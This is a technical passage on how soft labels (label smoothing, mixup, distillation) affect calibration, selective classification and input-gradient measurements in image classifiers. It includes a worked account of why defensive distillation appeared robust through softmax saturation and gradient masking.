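| Hard labels | 95.12% | 0.023 | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51% | 0.089 | 79.08% | 0.066 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 0.019 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 0.100 | 79.54% | 0.091 |

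On CIFAR-10, the label-smoothing network has an error rate of 0.045 and an ECE of 0.089, so at least 0.044 of the ECE comes from underconfidence. For mixup at α = 1, underconfidence accounts for at least 0.060 of the ECE. Both methods improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

The face-recognition networks of Struppek and colleagues are a more extreme case. At ε = 0.3, their calibration error is 0.32, of which at least 0.29 comes from underconfidence.

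### Temperature scaling after training

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence without retraining it or changing its predicted classes. The developer divides all the logits by one number T, chosen to minimise NLL on validation data.

Suppose a two-class model has a logit difference of 4 between its predicted class and the other on every image. Its confidence is then 0.98. If it is right only 80% of the time, the best temperature is 4/ln 4, or about 2.9, which lowers the confidence to 0.80. If the logit difference were 1 and the accuracy the same, the confidence would be 0.73 and the best temperature 0.72, which would raise the confidence to 0.80. An overconfident model generally needs a temperature above 1 and an underconfident one a temperature below 1.

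Scaling all the logits by a single number is often enough to correct overconfidence. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. They also tried vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers came out nearly equal. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear transformation of the logits, overfitted the validation data and increased the ECE to 25.49%.

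A comparison between hard-label and soft-label models should report calibration both before and after temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports both because differences in the scale of the logits can hide other trends in calibration.

If one fitted temperature removes the difference between two models, then by these measures soft labels changed only the scale of the logits. For the earlier two-point classifiers, dividing the hard-label model's logits by 3.4 reduces its slope from 10 to 2.94, and it then gives the same probabilities as the smoothed model for every input. If a difference in NLL remains after scaling, the models differ in more than scale.

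### Calibration with label smoothing

In 2019, Müller and colleagues compared two ways of reducing overconfidence, temperature scaling and label smoothing. The table gives the ECE for each, with the fitted temperature or smoothing value in brackets.

| Task and network | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Hard labels, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 56-layer ResNet | 0.150 | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) | 0.021 (T = 1.9) |
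| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) | 0.022 (T = 1.4) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) | 0.018 (T = 1.13) |

Label smoothing improved calibration in all three tasks, but temperature scaling did at least as well, so these gains don't require soft labels.

The results also help explain why label smoothing worsened the ECE in the experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues started from a much more overconfident network, with an ECE of 0.150 compared with 0.049, and used half as much smoothing. Soft labels are more likely to improve calibration when the hard-label model is very overconfident.

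In translation, label smoothing did more than rescale the logits. The network trained with hard labels had a better NLL at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried, but the smoothed network produced better translations, as measured by BLEU. Raising the temperature of the hard-label network improved its BLEU score slightly, but not enough to match the smoothed network.

### Calibration with mixup and distillation

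Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on four small image datasets, ImageNet and three text datasets. On the small image datasets, mixup generally gave a lower ECE than hard labels, label smoothing or the confidence penalty. The best values of α were between 0.2 and 0.4. Larger values continued to reduce overconfidence but increased the ECE, because the networks became underconfident. On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing with a 101-layer network but not with a 50-layer one.

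They also trained networks on blended images with the hard label of the more heavily weighted image. This didn't improve calibration the way full mixup did, so the soft labels appear to be essential. The benefit of mixup also lasted, with no upward trend in ECE even after 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The main comparisons don't include a temperature-scaled baseline, so they can't show whether mixup does more than rescale the logits. Theoretical and experimental results disagree. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) cites proofs that mixup can prevent miscalibration that remains in hard-label models even after post-hoc calibration. But *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found limits to how well post-hoc methods can calibrate mixup-trained models.

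In distillation, a student's calibration depends on its teacher, because a student that matches the teacher's logits also copies their scale. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (*Beyond Dark Knowledge*, 2026) combined distillation with mixup by giving blended images to both the student and a teacher that hadn't been trained on them. They report that this reduced overconfidence by an order of magnitude on CIFAR and ImageNet, and that students inherited calibration independently of accuracy. The distillation temperature controlled a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. Because the method also uses mixup, the reduction can't be attributed to distillation alone.

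### Selective classification

In selective classification, a model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, for instance so that a doctor can look at a difficult scan. Coverage is the share of inputs the model classifies, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. The trade-off between coverage and risk depends only on how confidence ranks the predictions, not on the confidence values.

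A model's calibration doesn't determine how well its confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 images. One has a confidence of 0.8 on every image, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which predictions to reject. The other has a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.42, but a threshold of 0.55 accepts all 80 correct predictions and rejects all 20 errors.

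Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. They varied only the smoothing value. Smoothed networks sometimes had slightly lower error rates at full coverage, but did worse than hard-label networks as coverage fell. To keep risk at or below 1% on ImageNet, all the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image. In one street scene, a hard-label network and a smoothed one both mistook part of the pavement for road, but the smoothed network was far more confident.

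The result is surprising because smoothing lowers the largest target probability without changing how examples rank. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly everywhere would rank its predictions just as well as before. Xia and colleagues trace the damage to examples that the network fits poorly. They compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to the largest logit:

$$\frac{\partial(\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}})}{\partial z_{\max}} = \epsilon\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

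Here $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the difference is 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be right and 0.040 for one that is 40% likely to be right. Training therefore pushes down the largest logit more than twice as hard for the more accurate prediction, even if the network is equally confident in both.

Among predictions on held-out images made with the same confidence, the smoothed network's largest logit was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while the hard-label network showed little difference. This supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it, because the formula describes how training pushes the logits, not their values on new images.

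Logit normalisation greatly improved selective classification for networks trained with label smoothing but made little difference for those trained on hard labels. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by the norm of the image's logits and uses the largest value as the confidence score. This helps smoothed networks because, among their predictions with equal softmax confidence, those with a larger top logit are more often wrong, and normalisation tends to give them lower scores.

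Temperature scaling can't make the same correction, because it divides every image's logits by the same number. With two classes, it can't change how images rank by confidence. Label smoothing therefore changes more than the scale of the logits, even when temperature scaling matches its ECE.

### Noisy and corrupted inputs

A temperature fitted on clean images can be wrong for altered ones. If the two-class model above kept its logit difference of 4 on corrupted images but its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, its scaled confidence would still be 0.80, which is 30 points too high.

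Thulasidasan and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to photographs from STL-10, a ten-class dataset. The hard-label network's confidence fell at first, then rose again as the images became unrecognisable. After temperature scaling, the same network lost confidence quickly, even when the noise was too weak to obscure the image. The mixup network's confidence declined gradually along with its accuracy.

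They also measured how well confidence separates STL-10 images from images that belong to none of the STL-10 classes, using the probability that a random STL-10 image gets higher confidence than a random image from the other group. For pure noise, the probability was 73% with hard labels, 96% with mixup and 54% with temperature scaling. For unseen ImageNet classes, it was 81%, 83% and 56%. The low figures for temperature scaling are puzzling, since dividing all logits by the same number usually changes how images rank by confidence only slightly.

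Label smoothing made selective classification worse on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ordinary ImageNet images with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 9,088 images (10%) on which each network was most confident.

| Smoothing value ε | Sketches accepted | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
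| 0.1 | 1,666 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Smoothing made fewer errors over the whole collection but more errors among the predictions in which the network was most confident.

Hu and colleagues studied mixup on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. The table gives their results for an 18-layer network.

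| Training method | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 3.34% | 17.56% | 75.45% |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 2.52% | 10.14% | 76.97% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 11.38% | 10.89% | 78.45% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 14.70% | 12.57% | 79.16% |

Increasing mixup's α from 0.2 to 1 improved accuracy on corrupted images by about two points but raised the clean ECE from 2.52% to 14.70%. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was 4.3% on clean images at α = 1, so at least 10.4 points of that ECE come from underconfidence. Hu and colleagues call this a trade-off between corruption robustness and calibration. But mixup at α = 1 was better calibrated on corrupted images than hard-label training, probably because its low confidence was closer to the lower accuracy there. A temperature below 1 could correct the underconfidence on clean images, but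 it would also raise confidence on corrupted ones.

The trade-off may be avoidable in some cases. Hu and colleagues also tested NoisyMix, which mixes hidden features and adds noise. On CIFAR-10-C, strengthening the mixing from α = 0.2 to α = 1 barely changed accuracy (91.49% to 91.45%) but raised the ECE from 4.17% to 21.17%. On CIFAR-100-C, it improved accuracy by 2.2 points but raised the ECE from 4.07% to 21.67%. They used one random seed, so the small differences in accuracy are less reliable than the large ones in ECE.

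### Adversarial inputs

On adversarial inputs, calibration also depends on the attack. If the attack stops just past the decision boundary, the top two classes are nearly tied, so the model's confidence in its wrong answer is at most about 0.5. Using the whole budget to maximise the loss can push that confidence much higher. The same model can therefore look slightly or severely overconfident, so a calibration result on attacked images is meaningful only if the attack, its budget and its stopping rule are also reported.

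A model can be less confident under attack and still misclassify just as many attacked inputs. In the two-point example, both models misclassify the input when an attacker moves it from $x = 1$ to $x = -0.5$. The hard-label model assigns the wrong class a confidence of 0.993, and the smoothed model assigns it 0.81. Temperature scaling would lower the first figure to match the second, but both models would still misclassify the input. Extreme miscalibration can also interfere with gradient-based attacks and make a model look more robust than it is.

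To compare models fairly, a developer can fit each model's temperature on clean validation images and keep it fixed for noisy, corrupted and attacked images. Fitting a new temperature for each kind of perturbation would assume that the developer can identify the perturbation in each input after deployment.

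## Measuring input gradients on clean and perturbed inputs

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy at fixed inputs, so a developer has to measure input gradients to find out how quickly a model's output changes as the input moves. The ranking of two models can reverse depending on which gradient, norm and images the developer chooses.

### The procedure

1. Choose the output to differentiate. For questions about robustness, this is the logit margin.
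2. Choose the attack norm and budget, and measure gradients in the norm that matches the attack.
3. Draw at least 1,000 test images, use the same ones for every model, and make perturbed copies of them.
4. Switch the network to evaluation mode and compute one gradient per image, counting any that are exactly zero.
5. Divide each image's logit margin by the norm of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary.
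6. Attack some of the images and compare the distances at which their predicted classes change with the estimates.
7. Report medians and tails for each kind of input and for several training seeds.

In training mode, the gradient for one image depends on chance, because dropout is random, and on the other images in the batch, because batch normalisation uses them to rescale the image's features. Evaluation mode prevents both effects. Averaging the loss over a batch also divides every gradient by the batch size, so the developer should sum the losses instead.

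### What to differentiate

| Quantity | Question | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, with the model's own targets | How strongly does the training objective depend on the input? | Models with different targets have different losses |
| Hard-label loss | How much can a small change raise the loss? | The gradient nearly vanishes when the model is confident and right |
| Probability of the correct class | How much can a small change lower the model's confidence? | The gradient nearly vanishes when the model is confident, right or wrong |
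| Logit margin | How quickly can an attacker close the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival? | The gradient grows with the scale of the logits |

The gradient of the training loss is zero wherever a model fits its own soft targets exactly, so it is unsuitable for comparing a smoothed model with a hard-label one. The hard-label loss, by contrast, is the same function of the probabilities for every model. Many attacks follow its gradient, so that gradient also indicates how well the first step of such an attack will work. Of these three quantities, only the logit margin is always zero at the decision boundary.

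### Matching the norm to the attack

Suppose the loss has the gradient $g$ at an image and an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. To first order, the loss rises by $g^\top\delta$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the largest rise that a budget of ε allows:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} g^\top \delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

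For a maximum-norm budget ($p = \infty$), the matching gradient norm is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute values, and for a Euclidean budget it is the Euclidean norm. For a two-pixel image with the gradient (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, a maximum-norm attacker moves both pixels by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.7. A Euclidean attacker can move the image a total distance of only 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.5.

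Using the wrong norm can reverse a comparison of two networks' gradients. Suppose network A's gradient on a CIFAR-10 image is 5 for one pixel value and 0 for all the others, while network B's is 0.05 for all 3,072 values. Their Euclidean norms are 5 and 2.8, so A looks steeper. Their $\ell_1$ norms are 5 and 154, so an attacker whose perturbations are bounded in maximum norm can raise B's loss about 30 times as much as A's.

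A developer who tests both norms needs comparable budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest multiplying the maximum-norm budget by $d^{1/p}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $p$ is 2 for the Euclidean norm. For CIFAR-10, a maximum-norm budget of 4/255 then corresponds to a Euclidean budget of 0.87, the length of a change that moves every value by 4/255.

Image size also affects gradient norms. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for many standard architectures, the $\ell_1$ norm of an untrained network's loss gradient grows as the square root of the number of input values. This dependence persisted after training unless regularisation was strong. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its gradient norm could be seven times as large because of image size alone.

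The size of the gradient also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) uses a standard deviation of 0.225 for ImageNet. The gradient with respect to the rescaled values is then 0.225 times the gradient with respect to the original ones, so the developer has to divide it by 0.225 before multiplying it by a budget such as 4/255.

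### Removing the logit scale

Soft labels usually change the size of the logits, and the gradients change with them. To compare loss or probability gradients without this effect, the developer can first apply temperature scaling to each model. This makes the models' confidence comparable on average, though not on every image. Temperature scaling fails for a model that classifies every validation image correctly, because lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, so no best temperature exists.

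The logit margin $m(x)$ needs no fitted temperature. Dividing it by the norm of its own gradient gives

$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_q}$$

The ratio $r$ is the distance at which the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at its initial rate in the steepest direction. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number $c$ multiplies both the margin and its gradient by $c$, so $r$ stays the same. For the cat photograph, $r$ is 10 steps for both the original classifier (2/0.2) and the copy with tripled logits (6/0.6).

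The ratio has to use logits. Both models reach the boundary in ten steps, but the developer would overestimate this by using the difference between the cat and dog probabilities instead, with all three classes in the softmax. For the original, this difference is 0.730 and at first falls by 0.043 per step, which gives an estimate of 17 steps. For the copy, it is 0.995 and at first falls by only 0.003 per step, which gives about 332 steps.

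With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. Suppose the cat logit leads dog by 2 and lorry by 3, and an attacker can reduce the lead over dog by 0.2 per step and the lead over lorry by 0.5. The boundary with dog is then 10 steps away, but the boundary with lorry is only 6. The developer should therefore compute the ratio of lead to reduction per step for several rival classes and keep the smallest.

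The ratio is only an estimate, because the slopes can change along the way. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, turn it into a guarantee by subtracting a correction from the margin. No perturbation smaller than ε changes a correct prediction if

$$\frac{m(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_q} \ge \epsilon$$

Here $\omega(\epsilon)$ is the largest amount, across all images, by which a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ can push the margin below its linear prediction. They could only estimate $\omega(\epsilon)$ by sampling, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

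The correction can be larger than the margin itself. Finlay and Oberman measured margins between probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average Euclidean gradient norm of 3.05, and the uncorrected ratio for an image with that norm is at most 0.33. But attacks found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.12. The estimated correction for perturbations of length 0.5 was 1.80, and the corrected formula guaranteed an average distance of zero.

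A developer should therefore check the ratios against real attacks. Finlay and Oberman ran several attacks, including one that uses no gradients, on 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

### Choosing the inputs

An input gradient is computed at a single point, so the choice of images affects the ranking as much as the choice of norm. Clean images should come from the test set. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking difference between gradient norms on training and test images, and suggest that networks may revert to the gradients of an untrained network away from the training data. Training images are especially misleading for models trained with soft labels, because the targets directly control the residual on those images.

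Adding random noise to an image tests whether the loss is as flat around the image as it is at the image itself. To match a maximum-norm attack, the developer moves every pixel value up or down by ε at random. This perturbation is as large as one from FGSM, but the effects of the individual pixels on the loss mostly cancel. To first order, the loss typically changes by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the input gradient, compared with $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ for FGSM. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient are equally large, FGSM changes the loss about 55 times as much, so a model that is stable under random noise can still be easy to fool with an attack.

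Common corruptions, such as blur or fog, often change an image far more than an attack does, and they reduce the accuracy of different models by different amounts. They can also raise the loss gradient without making the logits steeper, because the softmax is less saturated when the model is less confident. Gradient measurements on corrupted images are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy at the same severity.

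Measurements at points between training images favour mixup. They are useful for checking that mixup worked as intended, but not for comparing robustness.

Adversarial images made against each model show the input gradients at the points an attacker reaches. Near the boundary the softmax isn't saturated, so a hard-label model that looked flat on clean images may look steeper than a smoothed one, as in the one-dimensional example. However, each model is measured on different images, and an attack that fails because of a vanishing gradient leaves the image almost unchanged. The attack should lower the logit margin instead of raising the cross-entropy, and the developer should report how often it succeeds.

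A developer can give every model the same adversarial images by attacking a separate source model. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared sources by running PGD on them with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 and counting how often the resulting CIFAR-10 images fooled other networks. The table gives averages over three seeds for one strength of each soft-label method.

| Training of the source | ResNet50 fooled | VGG16 fooled | InceptionV3 fooled | DenseNet121 fooled |
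|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Mixup | 57.1% | 49.1% | 59.2% | 74.0% |
| Label smoothing | 47.5% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 61.8% |

A source trained with soft labels gives weaker attacks, so fewer of its images will be near the compared models' decision boundaries. But an ordinary source's gradients may resemble the hard-label model's more than the smoothed model's, which would make the attack stronger against the hard-label model. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* measures this resemblance by the cosine of the angle between two models' loss gradients at the same image, and proves a lower bound on transfer that increases with the cosine. A developer can report this cosine for each compared model, or repeat the measurement with several sources.

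### When gradients round to zero

The loss gradient of a very confident model can be exactly zero because of rounding. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this in networks that classify the bubbles on scanned ballots as marked or blank. The networks had no defence against attacks and classified more than 99.9% of held-out bubbles correctly. For a 20-layer ResNet, the gradient at the first step of PGD was zero for all 500 marked and all 500 blank bubbles tested. For a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all the marked bubbles but none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

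Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients by hand. For one marked image, the ResNet's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. This is below the smallest normal 32-bit number, about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, and it rounded to zero. The probability of the correct class rounded to 1, so both residuals and the loss gradient were zero. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the wrong class had a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ and the gradient was not zero. The software's default number format for convolutions, which stores fewer digits, can make zeros more common.

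These zero gradients made the networks look robust. When the attack used cross-entropy, the ResNet classified every bubble correctly even at a budget of 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the image with any other. When the attack used the difference between the two logits, accuracy at that budget fell to zero. For a ResNet trained on a larger set that included ambiguous marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, although a larger budget can't make an attacker's task harder. Under the logit-difference attack, accuracy was zero at both budgets. Mahmood and colleagues note that starting from a random point doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the gradient can also be zero at later steps.

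This kind of rounding would bias a comparison with soft labels. With two classes and ε = 0.1, smoothed targets keep the logit gap near 2.9, so the smoothed model's loss gradients don't round to zero. An overconfident hard-label model's gradients can, which makes the model appear flat. The logit margin avoids the problem because its gradient doesn't pass through the softmax. A developer who needs the loss gradient can compute the whole network in 64-bit numbers, which keep the wrong class's probability above zero until the gap exceeds about 700.

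### Text models

Text has no pixel values that an attacker can change gradually. A language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and the developer takes gradients with respect to these vectors. A small step away from an embedding rarely leads to another token, so the gradient norm mostly describes changes that nobody could type. A more realistic measure estimates the effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$:

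$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. The largest value over all permitted replacements is the counterpart of the dual norm for images.

The formula also removes an arbitrary difference in scale. Suppose one model's embeddings are twice as large as another's and the weights that receive them are half as large. The models compute the same function, but their gradient norms differ by a factor of two, while the estimated effect of a replacement is the same. Replacing a token is a large step, so the estimate can be inaccurate, and the developer should run the model on the replacements with the highest estimates to measure their actual effects.

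### Medians, tails and seeds

An average gradient norm can describe most images poorly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the $\ell_1$ norm of the hard-label loss gradient on 10,000 clean ImageNet images and split the images by whether ten-step PGD fooled the network. AutoAttack is a set of attacks that is stronger than PGD and includes some that use no gradients.

| Network and training | Mean norm | Mean norm where PGD failed | Mean norm where PGD succeeded | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
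|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 | 0.25% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 | 39.98% | 34.96% |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 | 2.77% | 0% |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 | 59.25% | 56.16% |

PGD failed to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 on only about 25 images. The average input-gradient norm on these images was 100,000 times smaller than on the others, probably because the network was so confident that its softmax had saturated. AutoAttack still fooled the network on all of these images.

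For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the images on which PGD "succeeded" include those the network misclassified without any attack. Its clean accuracy was 64%, and these images make up 60% of the group. A wrong prediction has a large residual, which raises the loss gradient regardless of the logits' slopes. Correct and wrong predictions therefore belong in separate rows of a results table. The ratio $r$ is negative for wrong predictions and doesn't measure their robustness.

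Attackers benefit from the steepest points, so the upper tail of the gradient norms and the lower tail of the ratios matter as well as the medians. In Finlay and Oberman's undefended CIFAR-10 network, the largest gradient norm was 122, or 40 times the mean. The maximum over a sample tends to rise with the number of images and is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. To look for steeper points, a developer can adjust the input to increase the gradient norm itself. Luo and colleagues used this method to check the Lipschitz constants of activation functions.

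Differences between training runs can be as large as differences between methods. In one transfer experiment in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, where attackers aimed for a particular wrong class, images from label-smoothed sources fooled DenseNet121 in 15.6% of cases, with an error bar of 6.2 points over three seeds. Models also need the same stopping rule. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training beyond the minimum of the loss could still improve accuracy, but it increased the gradients considerably and made the networks much easier to fool.

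### A sample results table

No published study appears to compare the input gradient norms of soft-label and hard-label models on both clean and perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues measured them for mixup only at points between training images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used mixup and label smoothing in their standard recipe for training transformers, so their own transformers have no hard-label versions to compare against. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proves that soft labels never increase, and can reduce, a Lipschitz constant of the adversarial loss. But this constant is a theoretical bound and, judging by its notation, concerns changes in the network's weights rather than its input.

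The numbers in the table below are therefore invented to illustrate how a developer could report results for two CIFAR-10 networks and a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. The gradient values are median $\ell_1$ norms over all images. The ratios are in units of 1/255 and cover only correctly classified images.

| Inputs | Training | Accuracy | Loss gradient | Margin gradient | Median ratio | 5th percentile of ratio |
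|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Hard labels | 95.0% | 0.02 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Clean | Label smoothing | 95.4% | 50 | 750 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Random noise | Hard labels | 90.1% | 0.4 | 2,100 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Random noise | Label smoothing | 90.5% | 90 | 800 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Attack on a shared source | Hard labels | 38.0% | 1,900 | 2,300 | 0.4 | below 0.1 |
| Attack on a shared source | Label smoothing | 39.5% | 600 | 850 | 0.4 | below 0.1 |
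| Attack on the model itself | Hard labels | 0% | 2,400 | 2,400 | – | – |
| Attack on the model itself | Label smoothing | 0% | 800 | 900 | – | – |

On clean images, the hard-label network's loss gradient is 2,500 times smaller than the smoothed network's. After an attack on each model, the hard-label network's gradient is three times larger. The smoothed network has the smaller margin gradient in every comparison, but its margins are smaller in about the same proportion, so the median ratios of margin to gradient are equal. These results show that smoothing made the logits less steep, but not that it moved the typical image further from the boundary. On clean images, the 5th percentile of the ratio is 0.2 for the smoothed network and 0.3 for the hard-label network. This might mean that smoothing brought the most vulnerable images closer to the boundary, but it would take several more seeds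 to tell.

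## Detecting robustness that is only apparent

A saturated softmax can make an attack fail without moving the decision boundary further from the data. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which seemed to stop nearly every attack until Carlini and Wagner divided the network's logits by a constant.

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* introduced the method in 2015. It has four steps:

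1. Train a teacher on hard labels with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on its training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the student at temperature 1.

The student has the same architecture because the aim is robustness, not a smaller network.

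The inventors reasoned that attackers follow input gradients, so smaller gradients should force them to make larger changes. At temperature T, the input gradient of the probability of class $i$ is

$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T}\Big(\nabla_x z_i - \sum_l p_l\,\nabla_x z_l\Big)$$

They concluded that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks every entry of the probabilities' Jacobian, whose rows are these gradients. This is true once T is high enough, but raising a low T can enlarge the gradients of a very confident network. At temperature 1, the copy of the cat classifier with logits 9, 3 and 0 loses only 0.002 of its cat probability in the first step towards the boundary. At temperature 3, where it has the original classifier's probabilities, it loses 0.024 in the same step.

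The argument has two larger gaps. First, the logits don't stay fixed, because a network trained at temperature T can enlarge them to compensate. Second, the deployed network runs at temperature 1, which removes the factor 1/T. The inventors recognised the second gap and expected the weights to preserve the lower sensitivity after the change of temperature, but said that this needed further formal analysis.

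The test of the defence used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack uses the Jacobian to find the pixels that do most to produce a chosen wrong class, sets them to a high value and repeats, giving up if it has changed about 112 input values without success. Each network faced 900 attempts, one for each of the nine wrong classes on each of 100 test images. The table gives the share that succeeded.

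| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed at T = 20, going from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Distillation at temperature 1 gave little or no protection, so the protection depended on the high temperature and not on soft labels alone.

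After distillation at T = 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a mean gradient amplitude below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 images without distillation. The inventors took this as evidence that the network was smoother, as the theory predicted. But they computed in 32-bit numbers, so many of these gradients had probably underflowed, which is a sign of saturation.

The inventors also estimated how many pixels an attacker has to change. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 14.08%. The attack could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3% of the image, so the second figure probably reflects that limit rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

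Defensive distillation makes the deployed network more confident, even though it trains on soft labels. Its inventors measured average confidence on CIFAR-10, counting wrong predictions as zero, and found that it rose from 71.85% at temperature T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since accuracy at T = 20 was 81.39%, the network's confidence in its correct predictions averaged 99.6%. The inventors considered the higher confidence an advantage and saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to exploit it.

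### How the defence failed

In defensive distillation, the softmax receives the logits divided by a temperature T during training, so the network learns logits about T times as large to reach the same loss. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an ordinary network's logits on MNIST summed to 5.8 on average, compared with 482 for a network distilled at T = 100. At deployment, T is set to 1, so the softmax receives these large logits undivided.

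The table applies this to the cat photograph, assuming that distillation multiplies all the logits by exactly 100.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled, during training (T = 100) | Distilled, deployed (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3, 1, 0 | 300, 100, 0 | 300, 100, 0 |
| Inputs to the softmax | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 300, 100, 0 |
| Probability of all wrong classes | 0.156 | 0.156 | about $10^{-87}$ |
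| Change in probability of cat, first step | −0.024 | −0.024 | about $-10^{-78}$ |
| Steps to the boundary | 10 | 10 | 10 |

During training, the logits' steeper slopes cancel the factor 1/T, so the probabilities are no flatter than in an ordinary network. After deployment, the gradient of the probability vanishes because the softmax is saturated, although the logits are 100 times as steep. Both tiny numbers in the last column round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is gradient masking, where an attack that uses this gradient has no direction to follow even though the boundary is still ten steps away.

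Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and computing the gradient from the result, and they simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The examples they found also fool the deployed network, because the division changes no prediction. Against a network distilled at T = 100 on MNIST, the attack reached its chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The higher success rate doesn't show that distillation made the network easier to fool, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

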